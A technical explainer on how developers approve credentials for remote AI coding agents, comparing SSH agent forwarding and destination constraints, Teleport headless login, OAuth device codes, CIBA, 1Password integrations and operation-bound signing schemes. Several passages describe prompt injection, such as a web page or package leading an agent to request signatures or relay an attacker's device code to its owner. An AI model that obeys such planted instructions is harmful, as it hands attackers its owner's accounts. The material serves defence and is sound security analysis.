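A touch requirement would have made this attack much harder, because the program would have needed a separate touch for each server. Even an inattentive developer would wonder why their security key blinked 19 times after one login. But an attacker can get one touch, and that might have been enough to reach the most valuable server.

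In a comment on *Restricting SSH agent keys* (Edge, 2022), Miller explained how an attacker can trick a developer into approving a request. The attacker waits until the developer does something that will require a touch, then sends a request first. The security key blinks when the developer expects it to, so the developer touches it and approves the attacker's request. In *SSH agent restriction*, Miller says this works because the prompt can't show which server the login is for or which machines the request has passed through.

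The victim may notice that the key blinks again for the real request, but this is a weak clue because people who use security keys are used to occasional repeated prompts. An AI agent makes the attack even easier because its owner expects requests at any time, so the attacker no longer needs to get the timing right. With several agents running, nobody could say how many prompts to expect.

The attacker may not need root either. The AI agent runs under the developer's account on the server, which also owns the forwarded socket. If the AI agent follows malicious instructions in a web page or software package, it can request a signature itself.

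### Avoiding forwarding where possible

Many people use agent forwarding only to reach one server through another. For that, Miller recommends `ProxyJump`, which Matrix.org also adopted after the breach. The laptop logs in to the second server itself, and the server in the middle just passes on encrypted traffic and never gets access to the SSH agent.

That doesn't help when the program that needs the signature runs on the server, as an AI agent does. But the developer could fetch the agent's commits to the laptop, then sign and push them there. orsissimo rejects this because it gets in the way of collaboration. That objection makes sense for a machine that several people share, but it is less convincing for an agent working alone on its own branch, where the developer ought to look at the commits before pushing them anyway. However, the agent then can't push by itself, for example to start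 a CI job and read the results.

### Destination constraints

OpenSSH's answer for people who still need forwarding is the destination constraint, a rule attached to a key in the SSH agent. It limits which servers the key may log in to, and through which other servers the request may come. OpenSSH introduced the feature in version 8.9, in 2022. Miller illustrates it with an example like this:

```
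ssh-add -h "scylla.example.org" \
        -h "scylla.example.org>medea@charybdis.example.org" \
        -h "perseus@cetus.example.org" ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

Each `-h` permits one step. The `>` sign means "through the server on the left, to the one on the right".

| Login attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| From the laptop to scylla, as any user | Permitted |
| From the laptop to cetus, as perseus | Permitted |
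| Through scylla to charybdis, as medea | Permitted |
| From the laptop to cetus, as another user | Refused: wrong account |
| Through scylla to cetus | Refused: no rule for that path |
| From the laptop straight to charybdis | Refused: the rule requires going through scylla |

A server can list only the keys that it may use. If someone on charybdis lists the keys in the forwarded SSH agent, this key won't appear, because no rule permits using it to connect from charybdis to another host.

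To enforce the rules, the SSH agent needs reliable information about where a request came from and where the login is going. It gets this in several steps:

1. **Adding the key.** `ssh-add` looks up each server's host key, the public key that identifies the server, in the laptop's `known_hosts` file. It sends those host keys to the SSH agent together with the rules.
2. **Session binding.** Whenever `ssh` connects to a server, the server signs the session identifier with its host key. `ssh` passes the identifier, the host key and this signature to the SSH agent, and states whether the connection is for a login or for forwarding. The SSH agent checks the signature and records the server. Each further step adds a server to the record, which becomes the path.
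3. **Host-bound signatures.** In an ordinary SSH login, the signed message doesn't contain the server's host key. OpenSSH added a form of login request that does. The destination is then part of what the key signs.
4. **The decision.** Before it signs, the SSH agent reads the account name, session identifier and host key from the message. It compares them with the most recent server in its record, and checks the path against the rules.

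Including the host key in the signed message stops someone who controls one permitted server from using that server's host key to vouch for a session with a different server. An earlier design lacked this protection, and adding it in the final version requires changes to servers as well as laptops.

A developer with an AI agent on a machine called devbox could add the key with `-h devbox -h "devbox>git@github.com"`. A program like the one at Matrix.org could then use the key only to reach GitHub, and every other login would fail before a prompt appeared. The developer should test this first, because the SSH agent requires host-bound signatures for forwarded requests, and a Git service whose SSH server doesn't support them will be unreachable.

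### Limits of the constraints

The constraints restrict a login's destination more reliably than the path it takes. A compromised server can pass its access on to another machine with a general-purpose relay program, and the SSH agent won't detect this. The server can also replay old session bindings to make the path look longer than it is, but it cannot disguise the destination. Miller therefore advises thinking of a rule as permission to use a key *through* a server, not *from* it. Listing a server means trusting it, and everyone who can control it, with the logins the rule allows.

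On GitHub, a destination constraint can name the server and the account, but not the repository. If the AI agent is allowed to push to one repository with the developer's key, a compromised devbox can also push to any other repository the key can write to, provided the developer touches the security key. GitHub's deploy keys, which each work for a single repository, would restrict access more than a destination constraint does.

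The rules also need upkeep. All the host keys must be in `known_hosts` when the developer runs `ssh-add`, and a cloud machine that gets a new host key every time it starts needs a new rule each time. Organisations can avoid this by using host certificates, because the laptop then needs only the key of the authority that signs them. When the SSH agent refuses a request, it gives the reason only in debug logs, which are off by default.

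Miller expected in 2022 that prompts would eventually show the path. In Tangled's March 2026 copy of the code, the prompt for a constrained key gives the account name but describes the destination only as a "listed host", and a comment marks the server names as still to be added. The account name is little help with GitHub, where it is always `git`. The prompt for an unconstrained key gives even less information. Constraints therefore reduce the number of servers an attacker can log in to by tricking the developer into touching the key, but the developer still can't tell from the prompt which server the touch will authorize.

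Software errors have also undermined the rules. OpenSSH 10.5 fixed a flaw involving the command that locks the SSH agent with a passphrase. A locked agent rejected session bindings along with all other requests, and could later treat a forwarded connection as a local one. Remote machines could then use restricted keys in ways the rules were meant to prevent. The corrected version reached Debian's development branch on 31 August, according to Debian's *accepted openssh 1105p1 1 source into unstable* (2026).

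CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-39832* describes a simpler fault in Go's SSH library, which silently left out destination constraints when it added a key to a remote SSH agent. OpenSSH is designed to reject a key if it doesn't understand the constraints attached to it, but that safeguard couldn't help because the constraints were never sent. Developers who rely on constraints should run recent versions of both the Go library and OpenSSH, and test that a login the constraints forbid fails.

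### Constrained keys can't sign commits

Destination constraints don't help the developer in the coffee shop, who needs to sign a commit, not log in to a server. The SSH agent enforces these constraints by reading the login message. A commit signature contains a label for its purpose, a hash of the commit and a few technical fields, but it doesn't name a server. Miller wrote that, as of 2022, a constrained key could not make such signatures at all.

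This still seems to be true. The code from March 2026 refuses to use a constrained key for anything it can't read as a login request. The notes for releases 10.3, 10.4 (OpenSSH, *release 10.4*, 2026), 10.5 and 10.6p2 list no change. Version 10.6p2, of 5 November, is the newest in OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026).

Miller suggested that a future version might allow a key to sign only Git commits when forwarded. Even then, the SSH agent would have to rely entirely on the path, because it would have no destination to check.

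For now, a developer who wants both protections needs two keys. One is for logins and has destination constraints. The other has none but is registered with GitHub only as a signing key, so it can't log in to anything. A compromised server could still trick the developer into signing a bad commit with it. To publish that commit under the developer's account, the attacker would also need the developer to touch the login key, or some other credential with write access.

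It also helps to keep the SSH agent out of reach of programs that don't need it. As of OpenSSH's *release 10.1*, the SSH agent no longer creates its socket in `/tmp` by default, because many sandboxes allow access to that directory. An AI agent in a sandbox that excludes the developer's home directory now can't reach the keys unless somebody grants access, for example by passing the socket into a development container.

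### Connected and awake

SSH agent forwarding sends the prompt to the developer, but only if the developer has an open SSH connection when the AI agent needs the signature. If the developer's laptop goes to sleep, the connection eventually closes, along with the forwarded socket, and a push from the server then fails. In the setup with the symlink, the request goes back to the Mac at home and waits there for a fingerprint. In such cases, the developer who built that setup commits without a signature and signs the whole batch later.

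Hosted CI runners mostly can't forward requests to a developer's key, because no developer logs in to them. The same is true of cloud sessions whose provider doesn't offer SSH access.

Forwarding doesn't solve the problem of requests at 3 a.m. either, because the developer is still asleep. The developer could leave the laptop connected overnight with a key that needs no touch, but this would be worse than having no presence check on a local machine, because anyone who controlled the server could use the key until morning. An attacker also wouldn't have to wait for somebody to connect, which took three weeks at Matrix.org.

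Developers who leave connections open can at least limit how long the key is available. Miller's standard includes a lifetime constraint, set with `ssh-add -t`, which makes the SSH agent delete a key after a given number of seconds. A key added at 9 a.m. with an eight-hour lifetime is deleted at 5 p.m. After that, the AI agent can't push until the developer adds the key again, unless it can send the request to a device the developer carries, such as a phone.

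## Approving from a second device

In second-device approval, the remote machine where the AI agent works sends a credential request to a server. The developer approves the request in a browser or app on a laptop or phone, and the server issues the credential to the remote machine. The developer's device never connects to the remote machine, so approval doesn't need an open SSH connection. It therefore works for cloud sessions without SSH access, and the developer can shut the laptop and approve from the phone.

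No authenticator traffic reaches the remote machine, so an attacker there can't send signing requests to the developer's key, which is what the attacker at Matrix.org did. However, the remote machine still receives a credential that it can use without the developer. The potential harm depends on what the credential permits and how long it lasts. The weakest part of the scheme is that the developer has to be sure the request on the phone came from their own AI agent.

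### Teleport's headless authentication

Teleport sells software that controls access to servers and to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers. Its command-line client is called `tsh`. Teleport's *Headless Authentication* explains how to use `tsh` on a remote machine that has no suitable browser or authenticator:

1. The AI agent runs `tsh ls --headless --user=alice` on the remote machine to list the available servers.
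2. `tsh` contacts Teleport's server, which stores the request under an ID.
3. `tsh` prints a web address containing that ID and waits. It also prints a command that the developer can run on a laptop instead.
4. The developer opens the address and passes a multi-factor authentication (MFA) check, for example by touching a security key.
5. `tsh` generates a new private key in memory and sends only the public key to the server, which returns a certificate valid for one minute.
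6. `tsh` lists the servers and exits. It never writes the private key or the certificate to disk.

Each `tsh` command needs its own approval, so an AI agent that lists the servers and then logs in to one needs two. But once the developer approves a command that opens a session or connection, the agent can use that session or connection without another prompt. `tsh ssh` opens a terminal session in which the agent can run many commands. `tsh proxy kube` starts a background program that connects `kubectl`, the usual tool for managing Kubernetes, to a cluster.

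Headless mode covers only those three commands and `tsh scp`, which copies files. It doesn't help with an ordinary `git push` to GitHub.

The certificate expires after one minute, so a thief has little time to use it. `tsh` also tries to lock its memory, which makes it harder for other users of a shared machine to steal the key, but this works only on Linux. Someone who already controls the remote machine could still interfere with a session that the developer has approved.

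An unattended AI agent also has to get the link to its owner, because `tsh` prints it in a terminal that nobody is reading. The company's desktop app, Teleport Connect, avoids this by detecting the request and offering to approve or cancel it. But the remote machine files the request before it has logged in, so presumably anyone who can reach the server and knows the name `alice` can file one too. It is safer to approve through the ID in the agent's own output than to accept whichever request appears in the app.

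### Carrying a code to a browser

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program access part of a user's account without the password. The program receives an access token, usually a bearer credential, and sometimes a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens.

OAuth has a mechanism for devices without a browser or a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs. Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, define it as follows:

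1. The program asks the authorization server for access, and can state which permissions it needs.
2. The server returns a long secret device code, a short user code such as `WDJB-MJHT`, a web address and an expiry time.
3. The program shows the address and the user code.
4. The user opens the address on another device, logs in, enters the code and approves or refuses the request.
5. Meanwhile the program repeatedly sends the device code to the server, by default every five seconds, to find out whether the user has decided.
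6. After approval, the server answers with an access token and perhaps a refresh token.

The program needs only outgoing web access and a way to show a line of text, so an AI agent can do this from a container or a cloud session. This is close to the login prescod asked 1Password for, which a person could complete somewhere else.

The short code is hard to guess. Eight characters drawn from 20 letters give 20⁸, or about 26 billion, combinations. If the server allows only five attempts while a code is valid, an attacker has a roughly one in five billion chance of guessing it. An attacker who did guess it could approve the request with their own account, but would not gain access to the developer's. The AI agent would then be working in the attacker's account, where it might upload private code.

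### Letting the server contact the user

In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), nobody carries a code. The server contacts the user directly, typically with a notification on their phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify these steps:

1. The program proves its own identity to the server and identifies the user, for example by email address. It can attach a short text called a binding message.
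2. The server returns a request ID and an expiry time.
3. The server contacts the user, who logs in if necessary and then approves or refuses.
4. The program receives its tokens in one of three ways. It can keep asking the server, wait for a notification that the result is ready, or have the server send the tokens directly.

The last two need a web address where the server can reach the program. A company that hosts AI agents can provide one, but an agent in a container on a laptop will usually have to keep checking with the server.

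In the OpenID Foundation white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) recommends CIBA for AI agents that work long after their owner gave the instructions. The agent can continue with other work while it waits for the user, who can answer when convenient. South also expects binding messages to give the user detailed context about the action.

The specification's binding message only helps the user match two screens. Both devices show a code such as `W4SCT`, and the user checks that the codes agree. The message should be short and use plain characters. A developer who can't see the remote machine's screen has nothing to compare the code with unless the AI agent also sends it in a chat. ConnectID (2026), a technical profile for an Australian identity service, instead requires the binding message to contain a readable statement of purpose. This is more useful to an absent developer,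 but the program asking for access supplies the text, so the statement may be misleading if a malicious web page has misled the AI agent.

CIBA also has an optional defence against unwanted prompts, which requires the user to give the program a secret user code before each request. The program isn't allowed to store the code, so an AI agent running unattended can't use this defence.

### Approving an attacker's request

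Attackers have used device codes on a large scale. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had used them since August 2024 against targets including governments, non-governmental organisations and companies in several regions. The victims received lures that Microsoft compares to messaging apps. By logging in, they gave the attackers tokens for their accounts. The attackers used a standard login method as designed, so Microsoft found no flaw in its own code.

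IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, describes the attack as a reversal of the normal sequence. The attacker starts a login on their own machine, receives a code and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real login page. Microsoft then sends the victim's tokens to the attacker's machine.

In April 2026 Microsoft described a more automated campaign. According to Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover*, the attackers checked 10 to 15 days in advance that each target's email account was active. OffSeq's *Inside an AIenabled device code phishing campaign*, an automated summary of Microsoft's findings, adds that the attackers generated codes on demand. Microsoft's codes normally expire after 15 minutes, so a code generated when the email was sent could expire before the victim opened it. Because the attackers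 generated codes on demand, the 15 minutes began only when the victim was ready to enter the code.

The usual advice about phishing helps little because, as Taiwo and Dubree (2026) point out in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, the victim is on a genuine Microsoft page and the MFA prompts are genuine too. A FIDO security key won't sign in to a fake website, but this website is real, so touching the key would complete the attack. Changing the password alone doesn't end the attacker's access. Walton (2026) says in *Revisiting sound guidance* that administrators must also revoke the victim's sessions, and advises them to turn off device codes wherever people don't strictly need them.

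The underlying weakness is that no technical mechanism links the requesting device to the approving one. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan (2026) call this an unauthenticated channel in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*. The server can verify that someone requested access and that the right user approved, but it relies on the user to know whose request it was, so an attacker only has to convince the user that the request is legitimate.

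Developers with AI agents are good targets for this, because they expect to receive messages like "I need you to log in, please enter this code". The attacker may not need to contact the developer. They could put their code in a web page or a bug report, with an instruction for the AI agent to ask its owner to enter it. If the agent complied, the developer would receive the attacker's code from a source they trust. This attack is hypothetical, but it differs from existing campaigns only in that the agent delivers the code.

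CIBA is harder to abuse, because the program must prove its own identity and there is no code to pass around. It is still vulnerable if an attacker who knows a username can get a legitimate service to send requests for it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly tries to open a company's administration portal while the administrator is asleep. The notifications wake the administrator, who accidentally approves a request while trying to stop them.

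### Current guidance

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body responsible for many internet standards, published Kasselman and colleagues' guidance in August 2026. It tells developers to assess the risk before using any scheme of this kind and to avoid the scheme if they can't reduce that risk enough. It then ranks the options:

- **FIDO cross-device login** is the first choice. The user scans a QR code with a phone, and the phone uses Bluetooth to prove that it is near the machine that wants to log in.
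- **CIBA** comes next, if the program knows who the user is and the server can contact them.
- **The device authorization grant** is for cases where nothing else is possible. It should not protect anything sensitive, valuable or critical to a business, and always needs additional safeguards.

The first choice does not work when the owner is away from the requesting machine. It resists phishing by requiring the phone to be close to that machine, but an AI agent may run on a cloud server on another continent. Other proximity checks, such as comparing the two devices' locations or networks, fail for the same reason. That leaves CIBA for most of this work. Teams should not use device codes to protect write access to source code or production servers, because that access is usually critical to a business.

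The guidance lists 17 safeguards and the limits of each. These are the most relevant to a remote AI agent:

| Safeguard | Benefit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept requests only from registered machines | An attacker can't start a request from their own computer | An attacker who controls a registered machine still can |
| Restrict what the credential permits | A deceived developer gives away less | The attacker still gets that much |
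| Issue short-lived credentials | Stolen access ends sooner | A refresh token lets the attacker renew it |
| Tie the credential to a key on the requesting machine | A thief has difficulty moving or selling it | The attacker can use it where it is |
| Limit the number of requests | Nobody can flood the developer with prompts | One well-timed request still gets through |
| Show who is asking, why, and what approval will do | The developer has something to check | A skilled attacker prepares the developer for the prompt |

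Registering machines is probably the most valuable of these, because it defeats the campaigns Microsoft described, in which the requests came from the attackers' own systems. It works better for a server that a team keeps for months than for cloud sessions that each start on a new machine. The cloud provider would have to vouch for each of those sessions.

### 1Password and Browserbase

An AI agent that works in a browser often needs an ordinary website password, which no authorization server can issue. 1Password offers second-device approval for this case together with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. The developer's own computer supplies the credential instead of a server. 1Password describes the process like this:

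1. The user pairs the 1Password desktop app with Director, Browserbase's AI agent. The two set up an encrypted channel.
2. When Director reaches a login page, it sends a request for a login that matches the website.
3. The desktop app opens a prompt. The user can choose between several accounts for the same site, then approves in the way they normally unlock 1Password, for example with Touch ID.
4. The desktop app sends the login details over the encrypted channel to the 1Password extension in the cloud browser.
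5. The extension fills in the form and signs in. 1Password and Browserbase then exchange new encryption keys, so that a later break-in doesn't expose earlier logins.

Each request brings up a new prompt, and the language model never handles the password. Browserbase can't browse the user's list of logins, but it may be able to tell that a login for a particular website exists, even if the user refuses the request.

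The prompt reaches someone whose AI agent runs in the cloud, but only on one computer. Pairing a second device disconnects the first. The setup also requires the desktop app, so Gregory can't use it for the phone approval described earlier. The product is still in Early Access.

1Password for Claude looks similar on screen, but the browser, the password manager and the user's fingerprint reader are all on one Mac. 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature when the two pair, and gives each agent session its own keys. Approved logins go from the desktop app to the browser extension without leaving the Mac, and the extension keeps them encrypted in memory until the session ends, for nine hours at most. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form. If the login fails, 1Password clears the form before Claude resumes reading the page.

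With Browserbase, the password has to exist in readable form, at least briefly, on a computer the user doesn't control. Encryption protects it in transit, but the user must trust Browserbase's machine to handle it properly once it arrives. With Claude, the user has to trust only their own Mac and the website, but must be at the Mac to answer the approval prompt. In both cases, the approval covers only the login. 1Password states that its guarantees for the Claude version don't extend to what the AI agent does after signing in.

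Companies that sell these products make much of the case for them. In 1Password's launch announcement, *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, Wang (2025) argues that people paste passwords into AI tools because they don't want the AI agent to stop and wait. This is plausible, but an approval prompt also makes the agent wait, and the announcement gives no evidence that users notice and refuse bad requests. South's white paper acknowledges support from WorkOS, including South's time, and WorkOS offers device-code login for command-line tools. Teleport also describes its own product. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan work for identity companies too (Defakto Security, Authlete and Okta), but their guidance deserves more trust because it went through public review at the IETF and much of it warns against methods that such companies offer.

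### A fresh gesture or a tap

When a user approves a request on a phone, the server may require a new signature from an authenticator, which needs a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN at that moment. Or it may accept a tap on "Approve" in an app where the user signed in last week, but that tap shows only that someone was holding the unlocked phone.

Teleport requires an MFA check for every approval. If the team has set up WebAuthn, the check requires a fresh gesture, and Teleport's server can verify the signature. Teams can also use the MFA of their company's single sign-on service, which may accept a weaker check.

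In both OAuth mechanisms, the server decides how the user must authenticate. In the device authorization grant, it must authenticate the user but may accept a browser that is already logged in. In CIBA, the program can request a particular strength of authentication, but the server does not have to enforce it. The server can report the level the user met in the ID token, a signed record of the login. A team that wants a fingerprint for every approval should configure the server to require one and have the program check the result.

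| Scheme | How the request arrives | Check at approval | What the remote machine receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport headless mode | A link, or a prompt in Teleport Connect | MFA every time | A certificate valid for one minute |
| Device authorization grant | A code to enter in a browser | The server decides | An access token, sometimes a refresh token |
| CIBA | A notification or message | The server decides | An access token, sometimes a refresh token |
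| 1Password with Browserbase | A prompt on the paired computer | The same as unlocking 1Password | Login details, which the extension enters in the page |

1Password's fingerprint prompt requires a fresh gesture, but only the user's own computer checks it, so the website gets no proof that the gesture happened.

A fresh gesture would probably have protected the administrator who tapped the wrong button half asleep. It also stops someone who picks up an unlocked phone. It does not protect a person who believes the attacker's story, since victims of device code phishing complete a full MFA check themselves. *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* (Gervais, 2026) argues that a biometric check should also link the approval to a specific action. None of the schemes in the table does this by signing one exact operation.

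### Requests that expire or pile up

A second device makes it easier to reach the developer, but the developer still has to answer in time. The example in the CIBA specification allows 120 seconds, and the one in the device code specification allows 1,800 seconds (30 minutes). After that, an approval has no effect. The server returns an `expired_token` error, and the program has to start again with a new request.

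With 1Password and Browserbase, a request can also get stuck because the desktop app is locked, which is likely if the user has been away for a while. Browserbase then warns that the request is taking longer than expected. The user has to unlock the app and try again, so the AI agent can't complete that login until somebody returns.

An AI agent could file a new request whenever the old one expires. Between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., this would produce 16 device codes lasting half an hour each, or 240 CIBA requests lasting two minutes each. Each CIBA request could trigger a notification on the developer's phone. To the developer, this would look just like the attack on the sleeping administrator, and a server that limits requests to stop such attacks would start to block the AI agent too. Denniss and colleagues advise programs to wait for the user before restarting an expired request. They were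 concerned about server load, but the advice is just as useful for letting the developer sleep.

CIBA lets a program suggest a longer expiry time, which the server may ignore. If a server keeps requests overnight and ten AI agents each file one, the developer will find ten prompts in the morning, each with a short code or one-line description. Approving them all takes about a minute, but checking them properly means opening ten task histories to see what each agent was doing and whether it still needs access. South warns that people who face too many requests will approve them by reflex, and receiving ten at once is likely to encourage that habit. An attacker's request would also be much harder to notice alongside ten others than on its own.

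Some of the approvals would be useless anyway. A program that polls the server for a token must still be running when the developer approves the request. If the provider has shut down the idle cloud session by then, the program can't collect the token. Even if the session is still running, the code may have changed since 2 a.m., and the step that needed the credential may no longer make sense.

When the developer is away, it works better if the AI agent files one request and lets it expire. The agent can then save its work, note which steps need a credential, and carry on with anything that doesn't. When the developer returns, the agent can explain what it wants to do and file a new request while the developer is there. The developer then has a description to read and waits only a few minutes for the result. npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, can have a queue for approving releases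 because finished work can wait overnight more easily than a login request can.

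## Approvals signed for one operation

A developer who touches a security key or approves a login on a phone usually doesn't know exactly what the AI agent will do with the access. With an operation-bound approval, the developer's signature covers one exact operation, such as publishing version 2.4.0 of a package, and nobody can reuse it for another.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that European payment rules already tie the payer's code to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid. Software for running AI agents is less strict. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten products and were able to test eight for this kind of protection. Four of the eight still let an action change after somebody had approved it.

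Operation-bound approval works with existing security keys. In a WebAuthn login, the website sends a challenge, normally a random number, and the authenticator signs it without interpreting it. A program can therefore use a hash of the operation as the challenge. Two designs from 2026, SUDP and Agent Authenticator, rely on this and let the developer approve on a phone, so it doesn't matter where the AI agent runs.

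### SUDP, from proposal to use

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which has three roles:

- **The requester** proposes an operation. This is the AI agent, together with every tool and memory store that its language model can influence.
- **The authorizer** reviews the operation and approves or refuses it. This is usually a person with a phone or laptop.
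- **The custodian** is a program that stores the developer's tokens and keys in encrypted form, and uses them once it has an approval. It can run on the developer's computer or as a hosted service.

The AI agent never receives a token. It gets a reference that identifies the token but can't log in to anything. Suppose it wants to publish version 2.4.0 of a package to npm:

1. The AI agent makes its usual call to npm, with the reference in place of the token.
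2. An adapter in front of the custodian intercepts the call and turns it into a standard description, *o*. This contains the action, the token to use, a hash of the package file, an expiry time and the number of uses allowed.
3. The custodian generates a random freshness token, *r*, which is valid for a few minutes. It sends *o* and *r* to the developer's phone.
4. The phone displays the operation. If the developer approves, the phone calculates a value *β* and passes it to the authenticator as the challenge. The developer gives a fingerprint or PIN, and the authenticator signs.
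5. The same gesture produces a key, *W*, which the custodian needs to decrypt the npm token. The phone sends *o*, *r*, the signature and *W* to the custodian. Together these form a grant.
6. The custodian crosses *r* off its list, so that nobody can use it again. It then recalculates *β* from the *o* it received and checks the signature.
7. The custodian decrypts the npm token, publishes the package and returns only the result to the AI agent.

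The value that the authenticator signs is:

`β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))`

*H* is a hash function and `‖` joins values. The label is a fixed text that prevents anyone from reusing a hash made for another purpose. If someone replaces the package file after the developer approves, *H(o)* changes, so *β* changes and the signature no longer matches. The freshness token prevents an attacker from submitting the same grant twice.

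The fingerprint or PIN also unlocks the token. The custodian keeps all its secrets in one encrypted block, *C*, and the key to that block, *K*, is itself encrypted, or "wrapped", under *W*. Neither the custodian nor the phone stores *W* permanently. They recover the secrets like this:

```
y = PRF(η)
W = KDF(y; η, label ‖ credential ID ‖ version)
K = Unwrap_W([K])
M = Decrypt_K(C)
```

*PRF* is a secret function inside the authenticator that turns the stored random value *η* into an output no other device can produce. *KDF* turns that output into a key. `[K]` is the wrapped copy of *K*, and *M* is the decrypted set of secrets, from which the custodian takes the npm token.

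A thief who copies the custodian's disk gets *C*, *η* and `[K]`, but can't decrypt anything without the authenticator. Even a faulty custodian that skipped the signature check couldn't open the secrets until somebody approved an operation. The developer needs an authenticator that supports the PRF function, and not all do. If the developer loses every registered authenticator, the stored secrets are lost too, so registering a spare is wise.

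### Seven security properties

Yu and colleagues define seven properties for a system that lets an AI agent use secrets. In a table, they rate existing products, including credential proxies, which add a credential to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds it. A rating of "partly" means that a product relies on an outside component or on a setup that its documentation doesn't commit to.

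| Property | Plain meaning | SUDP alone | Existing products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation can be traced to the user's approval | Yes | HashiCorp Vault: partly |
| Operation binding | An approval works only for the operation it describes | Yes | None |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can exceed the approved number of uses or the expiry time | Yes | None |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the AI agent doesn't reveal the secret | Yes | Aegis and IronClaw: yes; Claude Agent SDK proxy: partly |
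| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the stored data doesn't reveal the secret | Yes | IronClaw: yes; Vault and Aegis: partly |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory while it works doesn't reveal the secret | No | IronClaw: partly |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is useless in any other | Yes, with a condition | None |

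In SUDP, the custodian has to decrypt the token to use it, so anyone who can read the custodian's memory at that moment can copy the token. Preventing this requires special hardware such as a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine.

Rotation forward secrecy also depends on the service that issued the secret. SUDP changes its own encryption keys whenever the stored secrets change, but a stolen npm token keeps working until npm revokes it.

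The ratings show that credential proxies can hide a secret from an AI agent, but none of those listed prompts a person to approve one exact operation. The ranking is not neutral, because Yu and colleagues chose the criteria and designed SUDP to meet them. They note that a low rating reflects what a product is designed to do, not how well it does it.

The protocol itself adds very little delay. In 100 test calls on one machine, a direct call with a token took 0.45 milliseconds on average, and a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds. The test used a simulated authenticator and no person, so it left out almost all of the real delay.

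### Grants for more than one call

Approving every call would be impractical for a developer whose AI agent makes hundreds of them. SUDP therefore lets the developer set how many times a grant can be used. A single-use grant suits publishing a package. A standing grant allows unlimited uses until it expires, and Yu and colleagues suggest it for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. The developer can also approve a list of operations with one signature.

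A standing grant is less specific than an approval signed for one operation. If the grant covers pushes for the next eight hours, the developer can approve the repository and the branch but not the commits, because the AI agent hasn't written them yet. The signature still sets limits that the AI agent can't change.

### Agent Authenticator: mandates and fresh approvals

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) bases its design on this split between routine and high-risk work. Ganesan published it in November and has not yet built a full implementation, so there are no measurements. The security analysis is informal.

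Agent Authenticator is a program, not a security key, and runs separately from the AI agent. It keeps a different private key for each service, in secure hardware where possible, so a key for GitHub doesn't work at npm. The software that launches the AI agent gives Agent Authenticator the name of the site it is really connected to, so a malicious web page can't get the AI agent to supply a different one.

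The developer authorizes routine work by signing a mandate, which specifies:

- the AI agent's key and how well the hardware must protect it
- the services and actions that the AI agent may use
- the actions that need a fresh approval each time
- whether the AI agent may pass a smaller part of its authority to another AI agent
- an expiry date

The developer signs a hash of the mandate with a passkey, the kind of WebAuthn credential people use to log in to websites. The service keeps a copy of the mandate and checks later requests against it.

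For each request, Agent Authenticator signs a record called AgentData. It contains the service's identity and challenge, the action, a hash of the mandate and a counter like the one in a FIDO signature. It also has two flags, which replace user presence and user verification:

| Flag | Meaning | When Agent Authenticator sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `mb` | The AI agent is acting within its mandate | Routine and high-risk actions |
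| `ha` | A person approved this specific action | High-risk actions, after a fresh approval |

When the AI agent tries to perform an operation on the high-risk list, Agent Authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. The developer's passkey signs a hash of the AgentData, and this second signature goes to the service with the request. The service can check this signature itself, so it doesn't have to trust the `ha` flag.

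For routine work, the service can detect that nobody approved the individual action. A login that relies on a fingerprint from several hours earlier can misleadingly suggest that someone did. For example, a service could accept `mb` alone for a push to a test branch and require `ha` for a push to the main branch.

After these checks, the service issues a short-lived token that works only with the AI agent's key. The service has to limit that token to the approved action, or one approval could cover several actions.

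Agent Authenticator also keeps a signed record of every request it allows or refuses, so the developer can see what the AI agent did overnight. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable.

### An invented example: 40 calls overnight

At 11 p.m. a developer leaves an AI agent working on a software library in a cloud session. By 7 a.m. the agent will need a credential for 40 calls. Of these, 38 are routine calls to GitHub: 20 fetches, 10 pushes to the agent's own branch and 8 requests to start a CI job. The other two calls are high-risk: one to publish a test release to npm at 2 a.m. and one to change a setting on a production server at 5 a.m. Four of the CI jobs test the new release, so they can't start until it is on npm.

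| Approach | Approvals before bed | Approvals in the morning | Calls made overnight | Calls that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUDP, one grant per call | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| SUDP, standing grants for routine calls | 3 | 2 | 34 | 6 |
| Agent Authenticator | 3 | 2 | 34 | 6 |

If each call needs its own SUDP grant, the AI agent stops at its first fetch and gets nothing more done that night. The developer can't approve all 40 calls in advance, because nobody knows at 11 p.m. what most of them will contain.

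With standing grants, the developer approves fetches, pushes and CI jobs separately before bed. One signature could cover all three, and another could cover both high-risk calls in the morning, so the five approvals might take only two gestures.

Agent Authenticator needs three mandates because the AI agent uses three services: GitHub, npm and the company that hosts the production server. Keys for cloud sessions last only one task, so the developer would normally have to sign new mandates the next night. On a laptop, the same mandates could stay valid longer, leaving only the two high-risk approvals to sign.

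Six calls wait in both cases: the two high-risk ones and the four CI jobs that depend on the release. The AI agent can carry on with everything else.

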